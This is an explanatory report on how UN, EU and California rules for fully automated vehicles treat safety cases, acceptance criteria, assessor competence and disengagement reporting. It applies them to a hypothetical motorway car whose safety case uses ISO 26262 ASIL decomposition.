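On 24 June 2026, the UN body for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, and cover Levels 3 to 5. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the 30 July notification, so the objection period ends in late January 2027.

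The UN rules require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair explained that the rules rely more on this management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

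That approach depends heavily on the assessor's competence. At a drafting session in January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from another country. The British representative said they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Regulation 185 belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. If one authority accepts a checker, the car could therefore be allowed on the road in many countries whose own authorities never examined the argument.

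The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. According to a recital, they include criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. The rules would apply to a driverless version of the motorway car.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and has to justify it. The regulation mentions one fatality per 10 million hours of operation as a possible figure. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a fatality, so manufacturers will need other arguments. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that such an average does not reflect a particular kind of vehicle or road, and suggest, for example, comparing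 robotaxis with taxis. Their document gives no guidance on the regulation's paragraph about assessors' competence.

After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on how the system performs and show that this is consistent with the safety performance assessed before launch. If the motorway car's developer had claimed 99.99% coverage but the checker missed more dangerous proposals than claimed, the report should reveal the discrepancy, provided the company's records capture such misses.

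California finalised its new rules on 28 April 2026, and some of them take effect in stages. Applicants must describe their safety case and how their evidence supports it, but need not submit all of that evidence. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving. It therefore lets companies choose their standards and methods but requires them to explain the choice. The department can request more information about incidents on public roads.

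Companies must also drive a minimum distance in each phase of testing. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. At 60 miles per hour, 50,000 miles takes about 830 hours, but the motorway car needs about 300,000 hours to support its limit on needless stops. The minimum distance can therefore expose a poor system but is too short to confirm a claim about rare failures, so the safety case has to support that claim.

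California has stopped collecting reports on every disengagement. During testing, companies now report only cases where the test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The DMV considers the old reports uninformative because they included routine and precautionary interventions. But Fu, Seemann and colleagues relied on those reports to compare insufficiencies with faults. If companies interpret "malfunction or degradation" narrowly, the new data could leave out many cases where every part worked as designed.

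### Where ASIL decomposition fits into these rules

A permitted ASIL split is not sufficient proof that a vehicle is safe under any of these frameworks, but a developer can still use decomposition within the safety case. In California, for instance, the motorway car's developer could name ISO 26262 among its standards and explain why the planner is QM(D) and the checker D(D). The DMV also regards AI safety as a separate subject that deserves explicit attention, so the developer could hardly omit the planner from the description because of its QM label.

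The UN compares the car with a careful human driver, who would slow down for the lorry that is about to run out of slip road, whereas the simple checker would not. Even if the developer narrowed the safety goal to collisions that are the car's fault, the car would be less safe than the careful driver if its planner failed to anticipate the lorry. To satisfy an authority that applies the UN benchmark, the developer would therefore need evidence of how well the planner anticipates other road users.
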